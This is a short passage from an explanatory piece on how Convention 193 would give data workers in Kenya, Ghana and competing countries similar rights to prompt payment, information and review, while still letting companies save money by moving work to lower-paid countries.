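Convention 193 could ease this competition if Kenya, Ghana and their rivals all ratified it. It would give data workers in each country similar rights to prompt payment, information and review. Companies would still save money by moving to a lower-paid country, because the convention sets no common wage and lets each government decide whether self-employed workers should have minimum pay.
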